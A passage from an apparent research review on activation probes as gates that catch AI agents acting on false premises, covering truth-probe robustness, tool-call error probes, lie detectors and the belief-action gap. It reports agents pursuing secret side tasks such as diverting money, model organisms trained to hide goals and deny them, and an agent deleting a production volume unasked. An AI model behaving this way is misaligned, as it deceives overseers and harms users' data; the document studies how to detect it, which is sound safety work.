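Probes transfer better when their training data is more varied. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a single probe on more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, and it transferred better than probes trained on one task. The variety of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples. Varied training data seems the most promising fix for a gate, though somebody would still have to collect varied premises from agents' work and label them.

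### Unusual text, new styles and new collections

A probe may fail on unfamiliar text because the probe is bad or because the model itself separates true from false less clearly there. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing each probe on the same kind of altered text. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

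On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the text became less probable to the model, on every dataset and in all four model families. They also fell on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. Larger Llama models were no more robust, and possibly less so. Since these probes had been trained on the altered text, more training data of the same kind wouldn't obviously fix the problem. Agents read a lot of improbable text, such as log files, random identifiers and truncated command output.

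Changes that mimic how people really write seem to do less harm. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tested such changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's language, a doctor's clipped notes and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and changed one thing at a time. On new textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.775.

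| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The change of style removed about a third of the probe's advantage over guessing. Guessing scores 0.5, and the probe started only 0.275 above that. Training on all four styles recovered 0.06. Mishra and colleagues still call the truth direction largely robust to style, which is fair in comparison with the last row. On 84 questions written by real patients, AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models and 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones.

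Moving to MedMCQA removed about three quarters of the advantage. Mishra and colleagues ruled out question format as the cause by rewriting 100 of the questions to look like the training questions, which left the AUROC at 0.56. Differences in subject and style were too small to explain the drop. The remaining explanation is how each dataset was built, most plausibly how its wrong answers were written. A designer who invents false premises to train a gate's probe runs the same risk, because agents may act on premises that are false in other ways.

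The probes also systematically rejected correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had reported the same problem three years earlier. Even when a probe's scores still rank answers reasonably well, the threshold may need to change. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A gate with a fixed threshold would have blocked nearly everything in one style or let nearly everything through in another.

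Studies disagree about whether asking the model is more robust than using a probe. In the medical study, the two larger models were asked whether each answer was correct, and their probability of "Yes" ranked the answers about as well as the probe did. This ranking also worsened less than the probe's when the style changed. Haller and colleagues found the opposite with simple statements. As the text became stranger, the model's own true-or-false probabilities deteriorated faster than the probes did. The two studies used different models and changed the text in different ways, so the question remains open.

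### What a high score could mean instead

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to training a classifier to distinguish cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can rely on the ground alone, and it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. They argue that truth is especially hard to isolate because the training statements need labels that nobody would dispute. Such statements also tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and written in an encyclopedic style. A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed", or "true and contains no negation", would do as well on them as one that had learned truth.

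Training a probe without labels doesn't solve this problem. Contrast-consistent search looks for a property whose probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to 1, but truth isn't the only property that fits. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. The same holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property, so logical consistency can rule out some candidates but can't single out truth.

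The alternatives would behave very differently in a gate. In the invented example of an agent trying to free up disk space, suppose the premise "/srv/cache-2 contains only build caches" is false.

| What the probe has learned | How a designer could expose it | Likely score for the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, as far as the model can work it out | Change the evidence in the transcript and see whether the score follows | Low if the transcript holds contrary evidence |
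| Plausibility | Test on surprising truths and believable falsehoods | High, because of the directory's name |
| What most people would say | Test on common misconceptions | Unclear, since nobody has an opinion about this directory |
| A feature of the dataset | Test on statements from another source | Unpredictable |

Plausibility is the most dangerous of these. Agents make careless assumptions because the assumptions are plausible, so a probe that detects plausibility would let through exactly the assumptions that a gate is meant to catch. Marks and Tegmark's control suggests this is a real risk, even if plausibility doesn't fully explain what probes detect.

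Designers can include counterexamples in a probe's training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did this for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false belief. In 29% of its non-sycophantic training examples, the user was right and the model rightly agreed, so a probe that only detected agreement would get those examples wrong. A gate's training data could include directories named "cache" that hold someone's only copy of an experiment, and directories with alarming names that are safe to delete.

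Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not be reading what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By reversing everything the uncle says, the forecaster can make excellent predictions, but those predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle won't invest according to them. A probe trained on the correct labels could likewise turn a model's mistakes into right answers.

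### Beliefs put in by training

One way to test belief reading is to create models whose beliefs are known. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. These models held a hidden belief and said the opposite. Cooney checked that the belief appeared in their reasoning traces and carried over to tasks outside their training. For comparison, Cooney also used prompts to make 31 ordinary open models lie, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters each.

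On the prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that read the reasoning trace. On the model organisms, both probes and the probability classifier got sharply worse. The trace reader still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that could be read in the trace. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

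An agent that wrongly thinks a volume belongs to staging isn't lying, and it formed that belief during the task rather than in training. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about gates, because it suggests that how a model acquired a belief can affect whether a probe detects it. A probe that works well on facts from pretraining might miss something the agent has just inferred from a file name.

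### Premises that no training set contains

An agent can judge "production uses this volume" only from its context, so a probe is useful to a gate only if its score responds to the contents of the transcript. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this by putting supporting or contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before the statement being judged. The probes' scores generally responded to the context, but they often changed even when the context should have made no difference. An agent's transcript might contain one line relevant to the volume and thousands of irrelevant ones, which creates many chances for irrelevant text to shift the score.

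When the evidence is in the transcript, the multi-step failures are probably the most serious for a gate. To conclude that nothing else uses a volume, a model has to check every environment and find that none mounts it. That resembles the counting task, where probes did poorly with three cities. Negation is also very common in such premises, but the gate can often avoid it by testing the opposite claim. A change of dataset is unavoidable because each company's servers are in effect a new dataset. The medical results suggest that a probe could lose most of its advantage there without any visible sign. Changes in writing style and subject matter seem less serious.

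No training data can help a probe when the evidence isn't in the transcript. The same model reading the same text has the same activations whatever the facts are, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' argument about questioning an agent also applies to probes. PocketOS may have been such a case, since the agent said it had never looked up where the volume was in use.

A probe could help by detecting when the model has no basis for an answer. But the usual truth probe is trained only on true and false statements, so it may confidently score a statement as true or false when the model doesn't know which it is. To examine this, a gate's designer could adapt the method in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), which adds statements that are neither true nor false, changes how the training labels treat them, and measures how far the probe's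 boundary moves. The designer could use statements about made-up volumes and accounts that don't appear in the transcript. If many of these score as confidently true, the probe will let through the guesses that most need checking.

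## How well do probes catch false premises in tool calls?

Researchers have begun to train probes on tool calls and long answers instead of single factual statements, which is closer to what a gate has to check. But they label a call as bad if it differs from a reference call or if the agent was secretly working on something else. Either can happen without a false belief about the world, so the published error rates don't directly measure how well probes catch false premises.

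### Errors in the call itself

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect five kinds of error, which they call tool-calling hallucinations. The agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, choose an unsuitable tool, pass an invalid argument, leave out a required one, or make up a result without calling a tool. The probe gives a single score covering all five.

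The agents used three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to handle calculations such as loan payments, body mass index and carbon footprints. Each request came with a reference call. After standardising the format, Healy and colleagues labelled the agent's call wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference.

The probe uses the model's last-layer activations at the start of the function's name and at the closing bracket, plus the average activation across the arguments. A small neural network turns these into a probability that the call is wrong. The model already computes the activations while writing the call, so the gate has a score almost as soon as the call is complete.

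The best accuracy was 86.4%, on GPT-OSS-20B. But 76% of that model's calls were correct, so a gate that allowed everything would have been 76% accurate. On Qwen-7B the probe was 74% accurate, and allowing everything would have scored 83%. The separate rates are more useful to a gate's designer:

| Model | Wrong calls caught by the probe | Correct calls flagged by the probe | Share of the probe's flags that were right | Wrong calls caught by repetition |
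|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 18% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 24% | 34% | 45% |

The last column is a much simpler method, which runs the same request three times and checks whether the calls agree. It caught more wrong calls than the probe on two of the three models, and at least 99% of its flags were right. Healy and colleagues credit the probe with the higher recall (the share of wrong calls caught) on every model, but the figures they use for it average over correct and wrong calls. (The accuracies they give for repetition on Llama and Qwen don't fit the same mix of calls, so the samples may have differed.)

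Repetition requires several runs of the agent and can't catch an error that the agent makes every time. The study doesn't report how many of those repeated errors the probe caught, which would be the most useful result. The probe's rates may also be too favourable, because for two of the models they cover 2,411 calls, which is the size of the whole dataset, including the 60% reserved for training.

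Exactly where a probe reads the activations seems to matter little. Healy and colleagues compared ten ways of combining the last layer's activations on Qwen-7B, and the AUROCs all fell between 0.716 and 0.721. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses a linear probe on the last token of the call. This simpler design probably performs almost as well.

A more serious worry is that the probe may have learned to rely on incidental cues. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) warns that such cues can make a probe seem to separate good calls from bad, unless the test controls for them. In the calculation data, the tool could be one such cue. If a model fails more often on loans than on unit conversions, a probe could do fairly well just by recognising a loan calculation.

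In the PocketOS deletion, the agent was wrong about which environments used the volume. The call itself had no obvious faults, since the function existed, the volume was real and no argument was missing. A mistaken belief like this doesn't arise in calculation tasks, because the request already contains all the facts the agent needs.

### Predicting failure before the model answers

A gate might also use signs that the model can't do a task without tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested models on tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models. If this probe predicts that a task needs a tool and the agent is about to act without looking anything up, the gate could send it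 back to check.

But the probe may be recognising a type of task, such as a request for today's weather, which a model predictably can't answer without a tool. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the wording of a mathematics or programming problem predicts whether a model will solve it. It compared probes trained to make this prediction with a classifier that saw only which words the problem contained. On programming problems, the probe for one 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.81, and the word classifier had 0.83. On mathematics problems, the probes usually did clearly better than the word classifier.

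The signal weakened as the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues had it answer each mathematics problem five times and took the most common answer. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether that answer was right:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
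| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The neural network recovered much of the loss, so Lugoloobi and colleagues think the information is still there at high effort, in a form that a linear probe can't read. The evidence is weak. Each figure is an average over three test sets, and the AUROC for one of them is mostly noise, because that set has only 30 problems and the model at high effort failed about two of them.

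In a larger test, on nearly 3,000 competition problems, probes predicted what share of the model's attempts would succeed. The linear probe's rank correlation with the real share fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. So the loss of accuracy at higher effort looks real, and the recovery looks doubtful. By contrast, a linear probe for how hard human students had found each problem stayed at 0.83 or 0.84. The activations seem to encode a problem's apparent difficulty much better than this model's chance of failing at it.

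These probes read the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins. A gate reads at the tool call, after the reasoning, so it may lose less of the signal. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test this, and their tasks had no tool calls.

### Invented details in long answers

Agents often act on a specific detail, such as a file path, a version number or an account name. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented details of this kind as a model writes them. They had models write long factual answers, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to mark each name, date and citation as supported or unsupported. The probe scores every token, and a name's score is the highest among its tokens. This suits details that are only partly wrong, such as "born in 2002", where the error can be in the last two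 digits alone.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 65% of the unsupported details at a 10% false-positive rate. Adding small trained adjustments to the model's weights raised these figures to 0.90 and 72%. A form of semantic entropy reached only 0.71 and 39%, although it needs many more runs of the model. Training only on short trivia answers lowered AUROC on long ones by about 0.10, so a gate's designer would need training examples as long and messy as an agent's real output.

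A 10% false-positive rate is high when the probe checks every detail, because a plan with 20 correct names would trigger about two false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also tested the probes on difficult factual questions, stopping the model whenever a score passed a threshold. This meaningfully reduced wrong answers only when about half of the right ones were lost too. They don't consider the probes reliable enough for production use. Part of the measured error may come from the labels. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

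A probe's AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text written by a different model than on text written by its own model. The probe therefore seems to depend mostly on how the model it is attached to processes the text, and much less on anything private to the model that wrote it. This could help customers of closed models, who could run their agent's transcript through an open model with a probe. But the result would be a second opinion about the facts, and would reveal little about what the agent believed.

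The probes also target invented names, which are the wrong kind of error for many tool calls. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements link real things incorrectly. For example, "Only staging uses this volume" can be false even though the volume and the staging environment both exist. They also didn't target statements that contradict the supplied text, though an agent's premises usually depend on the text in its transcript.

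### Statements the model knows are false

Some false statements contradict what the model itself believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call these knowing falsehoods. An honest mistake doesn't count, but a statement that happens to be true does count if the model believes it is false. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result.
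2. The model says it when nothing pushes it either way, and says the opposite under pressure.
3. Training gave the model the belief, because the model couldn't have fitted its training data well without it.

A falsehood is contextual if the first ground applies, because anyone can identify it from the transcript. Otherwise it is introspective, and its label depends on what a particular model believes.

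Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, almost all with contextual labels or well-known facts. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The researchers then tested the probes on agents with an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also do something else. In one run, a user wanted to repay about ten friends after a holiday, and the agent also had instructions to send $5,000 to an unrelated account.

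The method added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each tool call and ran the model twice, once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes". The score for that step was the difference between the two probe scores. It didn't depend on the call's result, so a gate could compute it before the call ran. The method combines asking the model with probing it, and the added question could prompt a judgement that the model hadn't made while acting.

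The table gives the share of steps flagged at a 1% false-positive rate for the largest model in each of three families. SHADE-Arena contains office-style tasks, and BashArena contains system administration and programming tasks. The text monitors are Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the agent's own model, each reading the transcript without the agent's reasoning.

| Agent's model | SHADE-Arena, best probe | BashArena, covariance probe | BashArena, best of the three text monitors |
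|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 73% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 92% | 76% |

The covariance probe combines activations from six layers and measures how they vary together across the tokens of the question and answer. Its lead over the text monitors is clearer at a low false-positive rate than in AUROC. On Qwen's BashArena runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.980 and Haiku's was 0.976, but at a 1% false-positive rate the probe flagged 73% of the steps and Haiku flagged 35%. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, however, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the best probe. Probes did much worse on small models, and the best one flagged 14% of the steps on Qwen3.5-2B. Many earlier failures of truth probes also come from small models, so they may exaggerate how badly probes would do on current agents.

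The researchers set each threshold using the same steps they tested, which guaranteed the 1%, whereas a gate's designer has to choose the threshold in advance. They also counted every step after the hidden task began as a step to catch, but flagging a later step doesn't help if an earlier one already sent the money.

The agents in these tests knew what they were doing and that the user hadn't asked for it. An agent that mistakenly believed it was deleting a staging volume would be honest in saying that the deletion affected only staging, so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would let the call through.

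The question about unrequested actions could still help with agents that exceed their permission. The PocketOS agent might have recognised that nobody had asked for a deletion. But this broad question gave false positives on BashArena's long runs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked instead about "a hidden side task", which an overeager agent could truthfully deny having. Honest agents in BashArena also took actions that resembled the hidden tasks, such as turning off a firewall while looking for a fault.

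### When the transcript can't settle it

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on introspective falsehoods, where the same words can be a lie from one model and true from another. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One invents citations when answering questions about AI safety. The probe had to distinguish a model's denial of its own goal from its denial of goals it didn't have. A detector that relied only on the text would fail, so this test rules out reliance on the text alone, which could explain the results of Obeso and colleagues' probes.

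The probe's median AUROC was 0.91, but at a 2% false-positive rate it caught a median of only 40% of the false denials, ranging from 5% for one model to 94% for another. Asking the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and using their probabilities of answering "No" or "Yes" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% caught, so reading the activations added almost nothing on this test.

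Seven of the eight models were also used in Cooney's study, where probes did poorly. In a separate comparison against honest answers to control questions, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on those seven, compared with 0.75 for Cooney's best probe. The two studies used different questions and slightly different sets of models, but richer probes and more varied training data probably account for much of the improvement. Cooney's result therefore seems less likely to reflect a fixed limit on how well probes can read beliefs.

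In another test, the researchers did set the threshold in advance. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it always answered the same way. They added a hint pointing to a different answer. When a model followed the hint, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without it. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, a probe built as a small transformer caught 53–97% of the false replies on seven of the nine models, with 0–7% false positives. On the other two, which use the fewest parameters per token, the false-positive rates for this probe and the covariance probe ranged from 20% to 97%.

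### Who knows what the model believed?

All of these rates depend on labels for what the model believed, which nobody can observe directly. Smith and colleagues consider such labels the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. A tester has to establish the belief without using the detector, usually from the model's statements in another context, but the model may not hold the same belief in both contexts.

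In one example, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. It kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and they concluded that the instruction had changed what it believed about itself. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If a tester labelled every "I am Qwen" as a lie, a probe that correctly read the new belief would appear to have missed a lie. Looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent makes examples easier to collect, but Smith and colleagues note that it doesn't solve this problem.

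Each of Hollinsworth and colleagues' three grounds can go wrong in this way. The model may not have registered evidence in its context. In the `sudo` run, for example, the agent may have missed what the error message implied, and the first ground might still treat its mistake as a knowing falsehood. Pressure can change a belief as well as suppress it, because a hint that claims to come from an answer key also gives the model a reason to revise its belief.

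Training can produce a belief that appears only in some contexts. One of the eight models had learned to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave normally for free users. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials that it promotes Bird Labs when it was serving enterprise customers, and 2% of the same denials when it was serving free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't hold the belief that it promotes the company when it is serving a free user.

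The paper offers a similar explanation for the probe's worst result, on a model trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English. The probe's AUROC on this model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the transcript included an example of the behaviour, so perhaps the model hadn't believed that it had the goal until it saw itself acting on it. That is plausible, and a second method of reading the activations also did worst on this model. But if a tester can explain every miss by saying that the model didn't hold the belief, no result can count against the probe.

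Honest mistakes, such as a coding agent confusing two volumes, should be somewhat easier to label than lies. Smith and colleagues think that asking a model about a statement in several different wordings is often enough to establish whether the model believes it, unless the model is keeping up a lie. The tester should question copies of the run, though even in a copy, a question can create a belief that wasn't there before.

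Measuring a gate's overall error rates doesn't require belief labels. A tester who controls the environment knows which volume production uses, and can count how many calls with false premises the gate stops. Healy and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues similarly avoid the labelling problem by comparing the output with a reference or a web search. But the resulting rate combines different ways of being wrong, so it may not hold when their mix changes.

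### Which false premises the tests cover

None of these studies changes a fact about an agent's environment and checks whether a probe catches the resulting tool call. The table lists the closest test for each of the four ways to act on a false premise.

| Case | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Healy and colleagues' wrong calls, some of which the agents repeated every time | Whether the probe catches the repeated ones, and any error about the environment |
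| Hidden doubt | Obeso and colleagues' invented details; Lugoloobi and colleagues' predictions of failure; *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | Doubt about facts in the transcript, as opposed to general knowledge or ability |
| Overridden evidence | Hollinsworth and colleagues' contextual falsehoods | Evidence against the premise of an action, when the agent isn't hiding anything |
| Unconsidered premise | None | Everything |

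The hidden-doubt row is less reliable than it looks, because a model can invent a name or fail a problem without being unsure, and some of both must be confident errors. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* has the same weakness, because its labels record whether a model failed without a tool, not whether it doubted it could succeed.

A direct test could start from one recorded run in which the agent deletes a volume, and change only the evidence about whether that volume belongs to staging or production. In one version, an early tool result would state that production uses the volume, to test a case where the agent overrides evidence it has seen. In another, a misleading name and an outdated document would both point to staging, to make the agent confidently wrong. A third would leave out the evidence, and the tester could question the agent in copies of the run to see whether it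 was unsure. The tester would keep only the versions in which the agent still deleted the volume, and compare the probe's scores on them with its scores on runs where the volume did belong to staging.

A premise the agent hasn't considered would be the hardest kind to set up in a test. The tester can avoid mentioning other users in the transcript, but the agent may still think about them without writing anything down, and asking whether it has would prompt it to do so.

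## Does the agent act on the belief that was read?

A probe could show that an agent knows production uses a volume, and the agent could still delete the volume. What the agent does depends on its operative belief, which is the information about the world that governs its choice of action, regardless of what it says. A probe can accurately read a belief other than the operative one.

### What makes a belief operative

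Levinstein and Herrmann, whose negated statements had defeated the early truth probes, went on to ask what a pattern in a model's activations must do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a pattern can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: what the probe decodes is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
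- Coherence: the decoded beliefs fit together, and rewording a statement doesn't change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the pattern, in the way one draws on a belief, when it works out what to write.

Most tests of truth probes check the first three criteria. The probes' failures on negated statements are failures of coherence, and their poor transfer between tasks is a failure of uniformity.

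Use is the hardest standard to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but would behave very differently. They propose changing the internal pattern that was read as the belief and watching the model's behaviour. For example, a model is told that it is raining and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it take the newspaper, it was using that pattern. For a coding agent, one could push "only staging uses this volume" towards false and see whether the agent stops to check.

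Philosophers disagree about whether a belief has to be a stored pattern (Schwitzgebel, 2022, *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*). Representationalists hold that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content, ready for use in reasoning. Dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, hold that believing it means being disposed to act and react as a believer would, for example by going to the fridge when they want a beer, saying "yes" when asked if there is any, and being surprised to find none. On this view, someone who sincerely says that men and women are equally intelligent, but is surprised when a woman makes a clever remark, is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

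On the dispositional view, an agent that says a volume belongs to production and then deletes it only partly believes what it said. This view suits a gate because the agent's actions cause the damage. It also means no single answer or probe score can settle what the agent believes, so the gate needs a read-out tested against the agent's behaviour.

### A measure of the gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from October 2026, puts a number on how far an action departs from a belief. Let q(s) be the probability that the agent's belief gives to a state of the world s, let v(s, a) be the value of taking action a in that state, and let best(s) be the value of the best action there. If the state is known, the regret of an action is

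ρ(s, a) = best(s) − v(s, a).

An agent that is unsure of the state has to choose one action for all the possibilities. Let a* be the action with the highest expected value under its belief, and let E be the average over states weighted by q. The expected regret of the action it takes then splits into two parts:

R = E[v(s, a*)] − E[v(s, a)]

I = E[best(s)] − E[v(s, a*)]

R is the belief-action gap, the expected value lost by not choosing the best action under the estimated belief. I is the value of perfect information, the expected value gained by learning the true state before choosing.

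Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the premise that only staging uses a volume. Deleting the volume is worth 10 if the premise is true and −100 if it is false. Inspecting the volume is worth 8 either way.

| | Staging only (0.7) | Production too (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Inspect | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Best action in each state | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

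If the agent deletes the volume, R is 8 − (−23) = 31 and I is 9.4 − 8 = 1.4. Nearly all the expected loss comes from the agent ignoring its own doubt rather than from not knowing the answer. A gate that could calculate R would block this deletion without information about who uses the volume.

Now suppose the agent's belief is 0.99. Deleting is worth 8.9 on average, which beats inspecting, so R is zero. If the premise is false, the deletion still does the same damage. With these values, deleting is the best choice whenever the belief is above 108/110, or about 0.982, so R can't detect a confident error.

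R also depends on whose values are used to calculate it. A gate's designer would use the user's values, as in the table. The study inferred values from the agent's own choices, so its R measures whether the agent is consistent with itself. An agent that placed no value on production data could therefore delete it and still have an R of zero.

### An agent in a maze

The agent in the study, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a 9 by 9 grid written out as text. A locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to collect a key first. At every step it saw the whole grid, including its own position and whether it had the key, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions in total. For each decision, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to choose immediately.

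They estimated q with probes on the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three at its end. For the values they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to preferences. It looks for values that make the agent's actual moves as probable as possible, on the assumption that

p(a | s) = exp(v(s, a)) / Σ exp(v(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all four moves.

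These are the averages before and after reasoning. Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over possible states.

| Decisions | R | I | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| 2,465 where every probe was right | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| 762 in states new to the probes | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

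After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its decoded belief better, but the decoded belief was less precise. In states new to the probes, their readings gave the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The researchers conclude that reasoning didn't improve this fit simply by giving the agent a more precise picture of the maze.

Some of the fall in R may come from the vaguer read-out itself. Suppose the goal lies between two cells, so the best move is right from one and left from the other. If the probe gives each cell a probability of one half, both moves have the same expected value. R is then zero whichever move the agent makes, and all the loss from a wrong move counts as I. The results in new states look rather like this, since total expected regret barely changed (0.700 to 0.670) while R fell and I rose. Over all decisions,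 the total fell from 0.681 to 0.582, so there may be some real improvement as well.

The inferred values are less reliable than the beliefs. In new states, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. If the values hardly predict what the agent does, a large R is weak evidence that it acted against its beliefs.

For a gate, the middle row of the table matters most. Even where every probe had the state right, R after reasoning was 0.288, slightly higher than the overall average. A correct read-out was no sign that the action followed from it. (Nearly all of these decisions must come from states used to train the probes, because in new states the probes rarely got the position exactly right.)

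The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept in a small, predictable world. They caution that what a probe decodes may differ from what the model believes, and that the inferred values may not be the model's real preferences. They also say that their measurements can't identify the cause of any particular failure.

### Correct answers followed by bad actions

The researchers also questioned the model about the maze in separate calls. They examined three decisions in which the agent had walked into a wall, and in all three the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. These cases are illustrations, too few to establish a rate. The separate question may also have brought out information that the model wasn't using when it moved, so the researchers left such reports out of R.

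In these cases, if a gate only checks whether the agent has an accurate picture of its surroundings, the agent passes and hits the wall. The gate blocks the move if it instead checks the premise of the move itself ("the cell to the right is free"), because the agent's correct answer contradicts that premise. Similarly, a gate for deletions should check what the agent believes about the volume named in the request, which may not be the volume the agent was writing about.

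Agents with real tools show a similar pattern. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built three tests from 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered. They tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025:

| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a general description | over 98% |
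| Recognise the risk in the full record of the run | 60–88% |
| Act safely when placed in the same situation | 5–26% |

The drop is probably smaller than it looks. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The cases were also ones where agents had already failed, which lowers the last figure. Still, a model can recognise a danger in one setting and fail to avoid it in another. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better than several of the others.

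*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous physician-written cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.982, but in its written answers the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The 53-point gap the paper reports between what the model knows and what it does isn't meaningful, because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures ranking. The probe may also have learned to combine clues that the model never combines.

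A second probe in that study may be more useful to a gate. It separated the hazards that the model would report from those it would miss with an AUROC of 0.814. If a similar probe worked for tool calls, a gate could estimate whether the agent was about to use what it knew.

### When the choice settles

To find when the agent in the maze settled on a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose. The commitment point, after which its preferred move no longer changed, came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning trace. In the 753 decisions where the trace also stated an explicit conclusion, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

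In the maze, the agent settled on a move gradually, changing its preference six times on average. Scalena and colleagues had found that the same model tended to settle on an answer to mathematics problems in a single step. Even when the agent's eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again. So a gate that reads the agent's preference early can't treat a confident reading as final.

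The reports gave little sign that the agent changes its mind when it corrects a mistake about the maze. Throughout the reasoning in 46 decisions, the researchers asked six questions: whether there was a wall in each direction, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The answers were 82.8% correct before the commitment point and 83.0% after it. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes.

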